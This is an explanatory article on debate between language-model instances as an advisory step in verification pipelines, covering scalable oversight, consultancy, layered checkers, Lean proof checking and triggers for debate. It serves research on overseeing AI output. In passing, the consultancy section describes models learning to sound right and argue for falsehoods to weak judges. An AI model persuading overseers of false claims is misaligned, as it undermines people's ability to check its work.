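# Debate between AI model instances as an advisory step in verification

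## Verification pipelines and the two kinds of debate

In a debate between AI model instances, two or more running copies of a language model exchange arguments about an answer. Each copy, or instance, has its own instructions and its own view of the conversation. Researchers first proposed debate for training models and later for getting better answers from them. Verification uses debate more narrowly. A system that checks AI output sends most claims to exact tests and starts a debate only when no test applies or the sources disagree. It keeps the result as advice and does not count it as a pass. This arrangement can be called *advisory fallback*.

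### What a verification pipeline does

A verification pipeline is a series of checks applied to an AI system's output before people rely on it. The pipeline splits the output into claims that can be tested one at a time, runs the checks that fit each claim, and then lets the claim through, blocks it, or refers it to a person. Splitting is useful because a long text is rarely right or wrong as a whole. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites FActScore, an earlier method that breaks a generated text into single facts and compares each one with a knowledge base.

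Suppose, as an invented example, that a city council asks a language model for a report on its buses in the year after a fare cut. Four claims in the report need checking:

- (a) A table gives daily trips on five routes (12,400, 9,800, 11,300, 8,100 and 6,600) and a total of 48,200.
- (b) The report quotes the head of transport telling a council meeting that "the buses are full again".
- (c) The report dates the fare cut to 1 March. The council's press release has the same date, but the bus operator's annual report has 1 April.
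- (d) The report states that the fare cut caused the rise in passengers.

A few lines of code can add up the table, and a text search can look for the quotation in the minutes. Neither helps much with the date, because the report copies it correctly from one source but the sources disagree. The causal claim is even harder to check. Passenger numbers rose after the fare cut, but a new college also opened on one of the routes that autumn, and no document shows how many people would have travelled at the old fare. A pipeline of this sort runs exact programs first because they are reliable and use little compute, but they can't settle claims (c) and (d).

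The *proposer* is the model instance that makes a claim and defends it, here the instance that wrote the report. The *verifier* is whatever assesses the claim, which can be a program, another model or a council officer. A *deterministic checker* is a verifier program that returns the same exact verdict every time for the property it tests, such as whether a column adds up. A model that acts as verifier inside a debate is called the *critic*, and it argues about whether the proposer is right. The *judge*, a model or a person, reads the exchange and rules on the claim. In a debate over claim (d), the proposer would defend the fare cut as the cause, the critic might bring up the college, and the judge would decide whether the claim stands.

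In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic may agree or disagree with the proposer's solution, and the judge rules only on whether that solution is correct. Terms vary between papers. Zhang and colleagues call the proposer a "prover", a term from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful party makes a claim and a weaker one questions it before deciding whether to accept it.

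### Binding and advisory verdicts

A *binding verdict* accepts or rejects a claim by itself. If the five routes had added up to 47,200, the checker's result would be enough to send the table back without discussion. An *advisory verdict* goes on the record and can prompt further checks, but cannot by itself accept a claim. If a judge reads the exchange over claim (d) and finds for the proposer, the pipeline stores that finding, but a person or a more reliable procedure must still accept the claim. Passing on an unresolved claim in this way is called *escalation*.

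The restriction applies to acceptance because a mistaken acceptance sends the council a false sentence marked as approved, while a critic's mistaken objection means someone spends an afternoon checking the passenger figures.

Whether a verdict is binding depends on how the pipeline uses it, not on the kind of verifier. Bąba and Chudziak (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, define verification as a check that can reject or flag a candidate. Their candidates are argument graphs, which are diagrams of how the statements in a text support or attack one another. One check they propose, a solver that computes which statements survive the attacks on them, can lead to either outcome. The pipeline rejects a graph that the solver cannot evaluate, but it only flags a graph whose main claim is defeated, and the next reviewer can take that flag into account.

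Advisory fallback is a design pattern that combines parts from separate publications. It has no single founding paper and is not a formal standard. Bąba and Chudziak provide a clear precedent for the order of work. They put exact programs first, allow debate only under uncertainty, and leave to people whatever debate does not settle. Because debate can settle some cases, their design is not fully advisory. The precedent for the advisory half is *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026), a specification for recording what an AI system concluded and on what grounds. *TRACE* treats the verdict in such a record as advice about how well the evidence supports a claim. Whoever uses the record decides what to do with it under their own rules, so a cautious user may hold back a claim on which another would act. Chang and Chang also hold that debate cannot by itself certify truth. Combining the two halves is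 a modest inference from this work, and neither paper tests the combination.

### Judged debate

The word "debate" covers two procedures with different origins. In *judged debate*, opposing parties argue and a separate judge decides. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this procedure as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to assess directly. Much training relies on human ratings of a model's behaviour, and a rater who cannot see the flaw in an answer will reward it. In the proposal, a second model points out the flaw and the first model can reply.

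"AI Safety via Debate" describes debate as a zero-sum game between two agents. Both agents see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and picks the agent who gave the most true and useful information. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of the merits of both places. Instead, each agent attacks the weakest point of the other's last statement until they reach a statement that the judge can assess and neither agent can refute.

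The debate game proposed by Irving and colleagues depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If this is true, an agent's best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues treated the claim as an empirical question to be tested in each setting. The agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one, so the game does not force any agent to lie.

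The proposal's purpose was to train agents, using the judge's rulings as the reward. After training, a user can take the opening answer and skip the debate, so running debates at the time of use was optional. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, expressed the hope that such a method could help train systems for tasks beyond human ability while keeping them in line with human preferences. A later theoretical paper, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), describes the proposal as a scheme for safely receiving advice from highly capable AI. "Advice" here refers to the AI's answers, not to the status of the judge's verdict, which is binding within the game because it alone decides who wins.

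### Group discussion

In *group discussion*, several model instances read each other's answers, revise their own, and vote or converge on a common answer. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential version. Several copies of a model, with no assigned sides and no judge, first answer a question independently. The program then adds the other copies' answers to each copy's prompt and asks for an updated response. This step repeats over several rounds, though most of the paper's tests used three copies and two rounds.

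Du and colleagues aimed to get better answers at the time of use, with fewer invented facts and reasoning errors, without retraining the models. The intuition is that a student can solve an exam problem in two ways and look again if the results differ. Du and colleagues distinguished their method from that of Irving and colleagues, in which people assess the exchange. They also warned that the copies of a model can agree on a wrong answer and then affirm it with confidence. This *wrong consensus* is a hazard peculiar to procedures that stop once the copies agree.

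Papers usually call group discussion "multi-agent debate", but the term also covers designs with a judge. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 141 studies and found no widely accepted definition. Among the 151 designs in those studies, the participants decided collectively in 52.3% and a designated judge decided in 39.1%; most of the rest mixed the two or left the matter open. A reader therefore has to check who decides and whether any participant has a reason to disagree.

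### Why results for one do not carry over to the other

Studies of group discussion measure how often the group's final answer is right, compared with the answer from one instance working alone or from a vote among instances that never communicated. Studies of judged debate instead measure how often the judge rules correctly, compared with the same judge using other methods. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. They are interested in judges weaker than the debaters because scalable oversight is the search for ways people can supervise AI accurately even when it surpasses them. Experiments in which a group of equals improves its own answers don't address that problem.

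Claim (d) shows why the difference matters. Suppose three instances discuss the buses and all conclude that the fare cut caused the rise. Their agreement shows what they think, but it does not establish whether the claim would survive a critic with a reason to press the point about the college, or whether an outside judge would find the argument sound. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If group discussions drift towards a false answer because the participants are too ready to agree, that does not prove that judged debate fails, because a critic in a judged debate can hold out to the end.

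The theoretical guarantees for judged debate apply only to debaters that have finished training under the judge's rulings, as Kenton and colleagues point out. Their own experiments, like many others, use existing models without training them to debate, and treat the judge's accuracy as a proxy for how good a training signal debate would provide. An advisory fallback also runs its debates at the time of use, and may well use models that nobody has trained to debate. It combines the format from Irving and colleagues with the timing from Du and colleagues, so neither founding paper justifies it.

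### Consultancy, the usual comparison

Testing whether an opponent helps requires a version of the exchange without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced *consultancy* for this purpose. A single expert, the consultant, argues for one of two answers while the judge asks questions. The answer is assigned at random, so the consultant defends the right one half the time. The consultant may write twice as much per round as a single debater, so the judge has the same amount to read in both conditions. Any remaining difference between the conditions should come mostly from the opponent.

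They meant consultancy as a worst case of the usual training on human ratings. If raters cannot tell true answers from false ones, a model learns to sound right, and a consultant assigned to defend a falsehood is an extreme example. Consultancy also occurs in everyday use. Zhang and colleagues observe that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in effect in a consultancy. A council officer who asks the model to justify claim (d) and hears only its side is in the same position as the judge.

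The random assignment makes consultancy rather easy to beat, because a real model does not deliberately argue for the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues concede that the rule probably makes the comparison weak. One remedy is *open consultancy*, in which the consultant chooses which answer to defend. Elasky and colleagues use this as their main comparison, so that debate gets no credit merely for correcting a falsehood that the experimenter ordered. Many studies also test how well the judge answers without help. If debate beats consultancy but not the unaided judge, the judge does better listening to two models than to one, but has no reason to listen to either.

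### Why the test questions have known answers

All these experiments need an answer key to measure how often the judge is right, but a pipeline falls back on debate only when it has no key. Researchers recreate that situation by withholding the key, or the means of working it out, from the judge. In the general design, known as *sandwiching*, a weaker group tries to match a stronger group's performance with a model's help. In practice, fixed correct answers often replace the stronger group.

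The judge must also be at some disadvantage, or the debate would add nothing. Michael and colleagues used questions about long science-fiction stories that the debaters had read and the judge had not. General knowledge helped little because the stories were invented, so the judge depended on the arguments and short quotations from the text. Irving and colleagues had suggested this setup, in which debaters who know more than the judge stand in for debaters who think better. Other studies show the judge the whole problem and rely on a difference in ability. Elasky and colleagues pair stronger debaters with weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles, which they chose because a program can confirm every answer.

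Claim (c) is fairly close to these test questions, because the fare cut took effect on a particular day and a signed order in the council's archive might settle which. Claim (d) is much less like them. The cut may have brought in a third of the new passengers and the college the rest, and a test with one right and one wrong option can't represent that split. Zhang and colleagues confine their mathematical model to statements with a definite truth value, and Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to questions that no program can check. A designer who treats a judge's score on puzzles as the chance that the judge is right about the buses is extrapolating, and ought to say so next to the score.

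## Which claims a checker can settle and which are left over

The designer of a pipeline has to decide in advance which check handles what. Bąba and Chudziak propose an order for checking argument graphs, and most of it also suits a council report, although a report is much more loosely structured.

### Five layers, cheapest first

1. Exact validators run on every graph. They confirm that the required fields are there, that no two items share an identifier, that every link leads to something, that no chain of support runs in a circle, and that each statement occurs word for word in the source text. A fault blocks the graph, and the model that generated it receives the exact location.
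2. The solver runs on every graph that gets through and tests whether its main claim survives.
3. One model compares the graph with the meaning of the text. It receives the solver's findings along with a graph whose structure is already sound, so it can concentrate on meaning.
4. Debate follows only where the system is uncertain, for example when its confidence falls below a threshold.
5. A person decides whatever debate leaves unresolved.

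The order comes from assigning each property to the tool that can decide it with the least computation. A good detection record is not enough to show that a tool can decide a property. A model might find every duplicate in a test and still miss the next one, whereas a validator that only compares identifiers will find every duplicate. The amount of computation matters only when choosing among tools that can decide the property. A text search takes less computation than a model, but it cannot judge whether a quotation is fair.

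Similar arrangements had already been used to check step-by-step reasoning, and Bąba and Chudziak do not present the principle as new. They argue that ready-made tools exist for every layer of an argument graph. A pipeline also needs a rule for disagreements between layers. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a paper on self-improving agents, a mechanical rejection overrides a model's approval, never the reverse. The model stays on as an adviser because it catches errors of meaning that mechanical checks miss.

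### What the experiment measured

Bąba and Chudziak tested whether a model reviewer could do the validators' job. They took the argument graphs that human annotators had drawn for 112 short texts and made 404 defective copies, each with one fault: a missing field, a duplicate identifier, a link to something that doesn't exist, or circular support. The reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, examined all 404 defective graphs and the 112 correct ones three times each.

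Depending on the kind of defect, it flagged 96 to 100% in at least one of the three runs and 93 to 100% in all three. It found circles about as reliably as missing fields, even though finding a circle requires following a whole chain of links.

The reviewer did worse on the correct graphs. It objected to 11 of the 112, or 9.8%, and its verdict on 6.2% changed between identical calls. Objections were more common where a graph contained an exception, which is a premise that blocks an argument. In some of these cases the reviewer mistook the exception for support, although its instructions explained the convention. The typical call took about 2.8 seconds, compared with about one millisecond for the validator.

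When most graphs are correct, a 9.8% objection rate on correct graphs can produce more mistaken objections than valid ones. Suppose 50 graphs in 1,000 have a structural fault. At the measured rates, the reviewer would flag nearly all of the 50 and about 93 of the 950 correct ones, so almost two in three objections would be mistaken. Each mistaken objection sends a correct graph back for revision.

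Bąba and Chudziak chose faults that the validator was built to detect, so its lack of errors isn't really a finding. They also used one collection of texts, one format and one model. The graphs had only three to ten nodes, and earlier research had found that models get worse at graph problems as the graphs grow. The experiment is good evidence against using a model to check structure, but it did not test the solver or debate layers that Bąba and Chudziak argue for. They also did not run the five layers together, so the experiment doesn't show how many graphs would reach a debate or how many of those a debate would settle correctly.

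### Properties that nobody declared

Some faults get past every layer because no layer checks for them. In a further test, the same model added details to the graph of each text. The format limited three of these details to closed lists of values, and the model always kept to them. The fourth was the argument scheme, the type of reasoning used, such as an appeal to expert opinion. The format accepted any text for the scheme, with an informal instruction to use an established set.

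In 27 arguments across 24 of the 112 graphs, the model entered something that is not a scheme. One entry was "undercutter_argument", which names a way of attacking an argument. The validator had no list to compare it with, and the reviewer had no criterion to apply. With a list of permitted schemes, the validator could have checked by lookup whether each entry was a scheme, although this had seemed to require judgement.

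Bąba and Chudziak do not give a general test for telling a missing specification from a matter of judgement, but their example suggests one. The designer tries to write the rule down before looking at any cases. If two people with the same documents always reach the same result by applying the written rule, the specification was missing and the property belongs with the validators. If they understand the rule in the same way and still disagree about a case, they are exercising judgement. A property often involves both. A closed list of schemes would exclude "undercutter_argument", but somebody would still have to decide which permitted scheme fits a given passage.

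This attempt is worth making before any debate starts. Two models arguing about whether an undeclared value is acceptable have no standard to appeal to. A judge who picks a winner in effect invents a rule for that one case, and the next judge may invent a different one.

### What an exact check leaves open

An exact check can also cover less than its name suggests. A DOI is a registered code that identifies a publication, and a program can look one up at almost no cost. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that verify citations, reports that DOI lookup alone detected 57% of the bad citations in the first of three difficulty tiers, but only 12% and 9% in the other two. A successful lookup shows that the code exists, but not that the cited work supports the sentence. Verification by models costs about a hundred times as much as verification by rule-based tools and, according to *HALLMARK*,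 is worthwhile mainly where bad citations are common or where a person filters out the false alarms.

Lean is a language in which people and AI systems write theorems and proofs, and a program called its kernel checks every step. The kernel guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check whether that statement expresses what the mathematician meant. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* lists three ways the statement can differ from the intended meaning. It may be weaker than the mathematician's claim, stronger than what is true of the intended object, or vacuous because nothing satisfies its conditions. For example, "every even prime above 2 is a perfect square" is easy to prove because there are no such primes.

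Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. The theorem concerns positive whole numbers, but Lean's natural numbers include zero, and zero cubed plus zero cubed equals zero cubed. Lean accepts the false version as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it, so someone would eventually find the mistake. A misstatement that happens to be true is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a valid proof of it.

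Reading the statement is therefore a separate job, and can take a long time. A Xena post discusses a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a very large theorem in algebra, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the crucial definitions carefully. Other mismatches are plainer. Of 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI had not said that the code did, but a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it.

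Experts still have work to do after the computer has finished, as with OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The proof establishes that the theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. A committee of five experts reviewed the proof in November 2026. In an early statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) reported that they were comparing the proof's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, and its formal version with the informal one.

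Douglas and colleagues later explained why this was necessary. They write that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is whether the theorem proved is the one announced. The formal theorem that OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee formulated stronger tests, which the submission passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction relies on, a failing that no proof checker tests for.

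Checking a theorem in Lean does not show that the written proof beside it is correct either. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares the Lean and written versions of another OpenAI proof, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, and finds that they do not correspond. An AI system that translates a written proof into Lean is usually judged by whether Lean accepts the result, so it can change the argument along the way. The written proof may therefore have a gap even when the theorem is secure, which matters to anyone who wants to learn from the argument or reuse part of it.

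Finally, checkers have bugs. In July 2026 a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture got past Lean's kernel and, through an unrelated bug, an outdated version of a second, independent kernel. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, reports that Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report. By October they were shipping Lean with four additional kernels, one of which has a machine-checked proof of consistency (de Moura 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Running several kernels makes it much less likely that a bug will let a false proof through, but it doesn't catch a misstated theorem, because every kernel receives the same statement.

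### A ladder for coding agents

Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, offers a similar ranking for loops, which are standing instructions that let a coding agent work, check the result and try again without a person prompting each step. Macedo places each loop's verification on one of five levels:

1. a deterministic check, such as a program that must finish without an error;
2. a rule applied to the text, such as a required format;
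3. a result from the field, such as a customer's response, which is reliable but slow;
4. a model that scores the work against a rubric;
5. a person who approves it.

Macedo advises, "do not pretend that level 4 is level 1". The Yang–Mills proof shows how easily this kind of mistake can happen. Its derivation is on level 1, but people had to judge whether the formal theorem matched the announced one, which is on level 5. Describing the whole result as "computer-checked" treats both parts as level 1.

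In Bąba and Chudziak's five layers, each graph goes through the least demanding checks first and moves on only if it passes. The levels of Macedo's ladder describe how far to trust the main check in a loop. Debate has no level of its own on the ladder, and Macedo treats it as an elaborate way of separating the agent that does the work from the one that checks it. If a model judges the debate, the verdict presumably belongs on level 4, however many models took part. Macedo's third level, for cases where the best check is to wait and see what happens, has no counterpart in the five layers.

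Macedo also hand-classified 50 loops from a public library. Thirty-five relied mainly on levels 1 and 2, eleven on a model judge and one on a person. These figures reflect what people who write loops prefer and don't measure how well the loops work. Software is also unusually easy to test by running it, so a pipeline for council reports will probably leave a larger share of claims that a checker can't settle.

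### Routing the four claims

The bus report is an invented case. Under the rule from Bąba and Chudziak, its claims divide into parts that call for different tools.

| Part of the claim | First tool | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The five figures add up to 48,200 | Addition | Whether the figures match the operator's counts |
| (b) The quoted words are in the minutes, under the right name | Text search | Whether the context changes their meaning |
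| (c) The sources agree on the date | Comparison of dates, which fails | Which date is right |
| (d) More people travelled after the cut than before | Subtraction | Which months to compare |
| (d) The rise began after the cut | Comparison of monthly counts | The date of the cut, which is claim (c) |
| (d) A college opened on one route that autumn | Search of public records | How many new passengers were students |
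| (d) The cut caused the rise | None | How many people would have travelled at the old fare |

Claim (a) passes, and a second program can compare the five figures with the operator's counts if the operator publishes them. For claim (b), the text search should send the surrounding passage to one model. If the next words in the minutes are "but only on match days", the quotation is accurate but misleading, and that model can probably detect this without a debate opponent.

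Claim (c) may be underspecified. "The date of the fare cut" could mean the day the council's decision took effect or the first day passengers paid less. If the press release gives one and the annual report gives the other, the sources don't conflict, and the claim only needs to specify which date it refers to. If both documents date the same event, one of them is wrong, and the claim needs a procedure for conflicting sources.

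Claim (d) is also underspecified, because "caused the rise" could mean all of it or some of it. The pipeline can return the sentence to the proposer for a definite version, such as "caused most of the rise". The exact checks can then refute the claim but not establish it. If passenger numbers fell, or had been climbing at the same rate for months before the cut, the claim fails as it stands and no debate is needed. A solver would add little, because the report has no formal rules of inference for it to apply.

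Counts for each route can narrow the question further. Suppose the five routes together gained 6,000 daily trips and the college's route gained 2,000 of them. Students who use only that route can then account for at most a third of the rise, which weakens the college as a rival explanation for most of the increase. The council could also wait until the college closes for the summer and see how far trips on that route fall, although some of the drop may come from other passengers going on holiday.

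None of this shows how many of the remaining passengers would have taken the bus at the old fare. An analyst could estimate the number from a similar city that kept its fares unchanged. A program would do the arithmetic exactly, but somebody has to decide which city is similar enough, and two competent analysts may choose differently. That part of claim (d) goes to a model reviewer, and if the reviewer's answer is uncertain, it may go to debate.

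## Deciding when an uncertain answer should be debated

A reviewer's uncertainty alone doesn't justify a debate, because the debate may correct a wrong answer about the fare cut or talk the reviewer out of a right one. The *trigger* is the rule that decides which claims go to debate. A useful trigger selects claims on which debate will correct more errors than it introduces.

### The break-even accuracy

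Take a set of answers and let *a* be the share that are right before debate. Let *r* be the share of the wrong answers that debate corrects, and *d* the share of the right answers that it overturns. Wrong answers make up 1 − *a* of the set, so debate corrects *r* × (1 − *a*) of all answers and spoils *d* × *a*. Accuracy rises only if

*r* × (1 − *a*) > *d* × *a*,

which is the same condition as

*a* < *r* / (*r* + *d*).

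The fraction on the right is the break-even accuracy. Above it, so few answers are wrong at the start that debate spoils more right answers than it corrects wrong ones. The formula compares answers before and after an exchange, so it works for both judged debate and group discussion.

Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026) report the figures needed to calculate the break-even point in *iMAD*. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on six sets of questions, first alone and then in a debate among three agents with distinct personas. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the single model got 71.3% right. Debate changed 19.1% of all answers from wrong to right and 14.0% from right to wrong. The share of wrong answers it corrected, *r*, is therefore 19.1/28.7, or about 0.67, and the share of right answers it spoiled, *d*, is 14.0/71.3, or about 0.20. With these rates, debate breaks even when the single model's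 accuracy is about 77%. The single model was below that, and debate raised its score to 76.4%.

The same calculation for all six sets gives:

| Question set | Right before debate | Corrected (of all) | Spoiled (of all) | *r* | *d* | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.3% | 19.1% | 14.0% | 0.67 | 0.20 | 77.2% |
| MEDQA (medical exams) | 76.6% | 11.9% | 6.6% | 0.51 | 0.09 | 85.5% |
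| VQA-v2 (questions about images) | 77.5% | 9.2% | 5.7% | 0.41 | 0.07 | 84.8% |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 86.0% | 7.9% | 4.5% | 0.56 | 0.05 | 91.5% |
| MMLU (professional exams) | 86.8% | 6.9% | 4.2% | 0.52 | 0.05 | 91.5% |
| OKVQA (images plus outside knowledge) | 88.3% | 4.9% | 3.4% | 0.42 | 0.04 | 91.6% |

The single model was below break-even on all six sets, so debate helped on each, by 1.5 to 5.3 percentage points. Gemini 2.0 Flash is several generations old, so these figures illustrate the method and are not constants to reuse.

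*Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) reports a case in which debate slightly lowered accuracy. Three copies of the model GLM-4.6 answered 200 multiple-choice questions, and their majority was right on 152 of them, or 76.0%. Debate then overturned 6 of those 152 answers and corrected 5 of the other 48, which brought accuracy down to 75.5%. At those rates, debate breaks even at a starting accuracy of 72.5% and lowers accuracy above that. On MEDQA, debate raised accuracy by 5.3 points from almost the same starting accuracy, so starting accuracy alone can't show whether a debate is worth holding.

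General cut-offs are doubtful for the same reason. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compares 260 configurations of agents working on practical tasks and reports diminishing returns from coordination once a single agent succeeds about 45% of the time. That figure covers many kinds of coordination, and returns can diminish while staying positive, so it does not contradict a break-even point of 77% or 91%.

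### Why the break-even point moves

Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026) split *r* and *d* into more basic parts in *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*. They studied data cleaning, where one model proposed changes to a table and another criticised them. In their formula, the critic judges a proposal correctly with probability *p*, and the proposer turns a justified objection into a correct fix with probability *f*. If the proposer gives in to every objection, then *r* is *p* × *f* and *d* is 1 − *p*.

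If a critic is right 90% of the time, break-even depends on *f*. When the task is to spot bad cells in a table, the proposer can fix a mistaken flag by withdrawing it, so *f* is close to 1 and break-even is 90%. Parmar and colleagues put *f* at about 0.5 for repairing a cell, which lowers break-even to 82%, and at about 0.2 for open-ended writing, which lowers it to 64%.

Their experiments broadly fit this pattern. Debate raised Claude 4 Sonnet's F1 score for finding errors in 100 tables from 0.19 to 0.47 (F1 penalises both missed errors and false alarms). When the task was to write a whole cleaning procedure, all four models scored lower with debate, although none of the drops was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Parmar and colleagues report that the formula predicted the direction of the effect for all nine types of task, but they rated the critic's accuracy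 only as "high" or "low", so this is a fairly loose test.

They advise using debate only if the proposer is right less than 90% of the time, the critic can check each output against the source data, and the fix for an error is obvious. This advice is hard to apply when debate is a fallback for claims that no document settles, like the one about the fare cut. Debate is more promising on the parts of a claim that the critic can check against a source, which is another reason to narrow the question first.

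Difficulty matters as well. Parmar and colleagues found that debate lowered scores by 6.3 points on tasks the single model had handled almost perfectly and raised them by 3.2 points on tasks it had handled badly. Part of this would happen with any second attempt, because a near-perfect score can hardly go up. But *r* and *d* themselves also differ between easy and hard questions, as Fan and colleagues' results on GSM8K make plain. Their trigger sent about 22% of the questions to debate:

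- Among the questions it sent, only 14% of the answers were right beforehand. Debate corrected 86% of the wrong ones and overturned 90% of the right ones. Break-even was 49%.
- Among the questions it held back, 88% of the answers were right. Debate would have corrected 30% of the wrong ones and overturned 17% of the right ones. Break-even was 64%.

In the group that the trigger sent to debate, debate turned a large share of the right answers wrong, but it still raised accuracy substantially because few answers in that group were right to begin with. The overall break-even of 77% is misleading for both groups. For example, with the *r* and *d* of the questions held back, debate would make a set of answers that was 70% right less accurate, even though 70% is below the overall break-even.

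### A gate on one model's confidence

Baba and Chudziak, who also proposed the five-layer order of checks, tested a simple trigger for debate in *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026). They used 2,407 pairs of statements from student essays. For each pair, the system had to decide whether one statement supports the other, attacks it, or has no bearing on it. A "manager" model estimated the probability of each label, and the system accepted the most probable label if its probability was above a threshold. Otherwise, two debaters argued for the two most probable labels over two rounds, and a stronger model judged the debate.

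They scored the results by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and averages performance over the three labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

| Threshold | Pairs debated | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| No debate | 0 | 0.562 |
| 0.50 | 168 (7%) | 0.571 |
| 0.60 | 286 (12%) | 0.583 |
| 0.70 | 332 (14%) | 0.585 |
| 0.75 | 1,160 (48%) | 0.571 |
| Debate on every pair | 2,407 (100%) | 0.561 |

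Debating every pair improved 249 labels and worsened 236, a net gain of 13. Debating only the pairs selected by the 0.70 threshold improved 84 labels and worsened 48, a net gain of 36. Selective debate did better because it skipped the other 2,075 pairs, where, by subtraction, debate improved 165 labels and worsened 188.

The size of the gain is much less certain than its direction. Baba and Chudziak chose 0.70 after seeing the scores on the test set, so 0.585 is the best of several attempts. Scores barely change between 0.60 and 0.70, which is some evidence that the choice was not a fluke. A bigger concern is that nearly two thirds of the rise in macro-F1 comes from improvement on the "attack" label, which applies to only 42 pairs.

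Some of the benefit may come from having a stronger model judge the uncertain pairs, rather than from the debate itself. The same model scored 0.578 when it labelled every pair alone, without a debate. Baba and Chudziak did not test whether the difference between 0.578 and 0.585 is statistically significant. They also did not test sending only the uncertain pairs to the stronger model without a debate, which would take less computation than debating them.

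In the table, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.75 more than triples the share of pairs going to debate, probably because the manager's estimates cluster around a few round numbers. A designer who sets the threshold slightly too high could therefore lose most of the gain.

### Confidence, hesitation and disagreement as triggers

*Debate Only When Necessary* (Eo, Moon and colleagues, 2025) presents DOWN, a system that uses a model's confidence in its answer to decide whether to hold a debate. DOWN measures confidence as the average probability the model assigned to the tokens, or word fragments, in the answer. If the average is above a threshold, DOWN accepts the answer. Otherwise two more instances answer, and all three revise after seeing one another's answers and confidence scores. When a model's provider does not expose token probabilities, DOWN prompts the model to state its confidence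 as a number.

On 756 reasoning questions, DOWN with a final vote beat full debate or came within a quarter of a percentage point of it for all five models tested. It averaged between one and two model calls per question, compared with six for full debate. The results on a second set of only 229 questions are harder to interpret. Llama-3.3 70B gained about two points over working alone, with an average of 1.07 calls. That average implies only about three debates, which is too few to account for about five more correct answers, so something other than debate, perhaps a difference in prompts, must explain part of the gain.

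An average can also hide one doubtful token in a long, otherwise confident answer. In *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026) look only at the tokens that state the final answer. They take the lowest probability among these tokens and the highest entropy, which measures how evenly the model spread its probability over the alternatives. If either indicates doubt, the system brings in one other instance at a time, first to attack the answer and then to support it. Yoa and colleagues prove that this selective approach improves on a single model, but their proof assumes that the exchange does no harm on average when no consulted instance has the right answer, which excludes much of the *d* defined above.

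Fan and colleagues found that models often stated as much confidence in wrong answers as in right ones, so they built a trigger that looks for signs of hesitation in the model's text. *iMAD* asks the model to answer, argue against its own answer, and give a confidence score for each side. A program then extracts 41 features from the text, including hedging words, contrasts, readability and counts of parts of speech. A small neural network turns these features into a single score, and a score below 0.7 starts a debate.

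The network learned from two question sets that were not used in the evaluation. Its training labels recorded only whether each answer was right, so they did not separate wrong answers that debate could correct from those it could not, although the trigger is meant to find the correctable ones. Even so, *iMAD* reached 84.8% on GSM8K, compared with 72.6% for DOWN. The comparison slightly disadvantages DOWN, because Fan and colleagues fixed its threshold at 0.8, whereas its designers intended users to tune it on labelled examples of the task.

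Other evidence supports distrusting stated confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' own confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number.

**Disagreement.** A designer can also ask more than one model and start a debate if the answers differ. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *HCP-MAD*, use two different models for this. In *MediHive* (2026), a group of medical specialist agents debates only if no answer has enough support, for example 80% of the group. Neither method needs access to token probabilities, but both pay for at least two answers to every question, including the easy ones. (A conflict between documents is also a kind of disagreement, but it calls for a different procedure.)

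A trigger based on disagreement selects both wrong answers that debate can correct and right answers that it is especially likely to overturn. Li and colleagues found that when the initial majority was right, disagreement among the copies was a good predictor of whether discussion would overturn it, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

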